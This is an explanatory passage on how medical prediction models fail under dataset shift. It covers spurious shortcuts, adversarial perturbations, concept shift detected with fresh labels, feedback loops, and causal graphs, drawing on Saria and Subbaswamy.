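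Lungs with pneumonia look the same in both hospitals, so someone who reads the lungs could diagnose it at either. But if the model's representation consists mainly of the mark, a healthy patient's X-ray from the second hospital has hundreds of close neighbours in the training data, and the model was right about nearly all of them. Held-out data from the first hospital would also show a good local fit, because the mark predicted pneumonia there too. A similarity measure that included the appearance of the lungs might expose the problem, because X-rays with both a mark and healthy lungs were rare in training.

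Deliberate changes to an input can have the same effect. Saria and Subbaswamy describe models with many input features as fragile when tiny alterations change their predictions. An alteration to an image can be too small for a person to see and still make the model confidently wrong. Measured on raw inputs, the altered image is about as close to the training data as the original was, and the model's accuracy on the neighbours hardly changes either. A fragile model has a very large constant L_f in the error bound, so even a small distance allows a large error, but a score based on distance alone leaves out L_f.

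Distances between representations may react more strongly, but an attacker who knows how the score works can try to deceive both it and the model, as Papernot and McDaniel found with their own method. Saria and Subbaswamy instead recommend training the model against the most harmful small changes. Some training methods provide a certificate, a proven limit on how much damage such changes can do. A certificate covers only changes of the size and type it was written for, and it doesn't address concept shift, where the input hasn't been altered.

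### What fresh labels and causal knowledge add

The proof about concept shift assumes that the score uses only old data, so it doesn't apply to a score that also uses new answers. In the sepsis example, a few new answers are enough to detect the change. If the hospital follows up ten of the patients, the chance that the model is right about three or fewer is less than 1 in 1,000 at the old accuracy of 80%, and 88% at the new accuracy of 20%. Detecting a smaller change takes many more patients. The hospital would need about 420 to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 75%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

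Users also learn the true outcomes late. If a model predicts whether a patient will die within 30 days, they can't know for a month whether today's predictions are right, and by then they will have acted on many more predictions.

A hospital that sends refused cases to an expert will learn the correct answers for those cases, but perhaps for none of the predictions it accepted. It would then miss a concept shift among patients who look familiar. Checking a random sample of accepted predictions, even a few per cent of them, avoids this.

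Outcomes can mislead too, because people act on predictions. Suppose the hospital changed its policy because of the model's warnings. Most of the patients the model warned about now stay well, so it appears wrong even though it has been useful. If the developers retrain it on the new records, it will learn that such patients are at low risk. Doctors may then no longer treat them immediately, and their risk will return to 87.5%. Saria and Subbaswamy call such effects feedback loops and warn that they are dangerous.

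Causal knowledge can prevent some of these failures before any new answers arrive. Saria and Subbaswamy describe a framework in which developers draw a graph of how the data arise, with arrows from causes to effects, and mark the parts that may change between settings. An algorithm then finds which parts of the process to model so that the marked changes don't affect the predictions.

In the hospital, test results influence treatment, and both influence sepsis. The treatment policy is the part most likely to change, so the developers should predict the risk separately for patients who are treated immediately and those who aren't. Those risks, 12.5% and 87.5%, are the same under both policies, and a doctor deciding on treatment can compare them. The density and local-fit criteria can then be applied to each prediction with the treatment included as an input, so a prediction for a treatment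 that was rare in the old records will have few neighbours.

This requires that the hospital recorded who received treatment, and that doctors under the old policy did not choose whom to treat based on something missing from the records. If they gave antibiotics immediately only to patients who looked especially ill, the 12.5% would overstate the risk for everyone else who gets the treatment. The developers also have to anticipate the change. A graph that marks the treatment policy as unstable does not help if the laboratory replaces its equipment and the test results change meaning.

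People can look for failures that nobody anticipated. Saria and Subbaswamy mention projects that ask users or paid volunteers to find cases where a model is confident but wrong. These searches bring in knowledge that is in neither the model nor its data, which a density score lacks when an input looks familiar. Saria and Subbaswamy also recommend that developers publish the changes they considered, so that a hospital can check whether its own situation is among them. They describe how to tell when a deployed model needs an update, and how to update it safely, as largely open problems.
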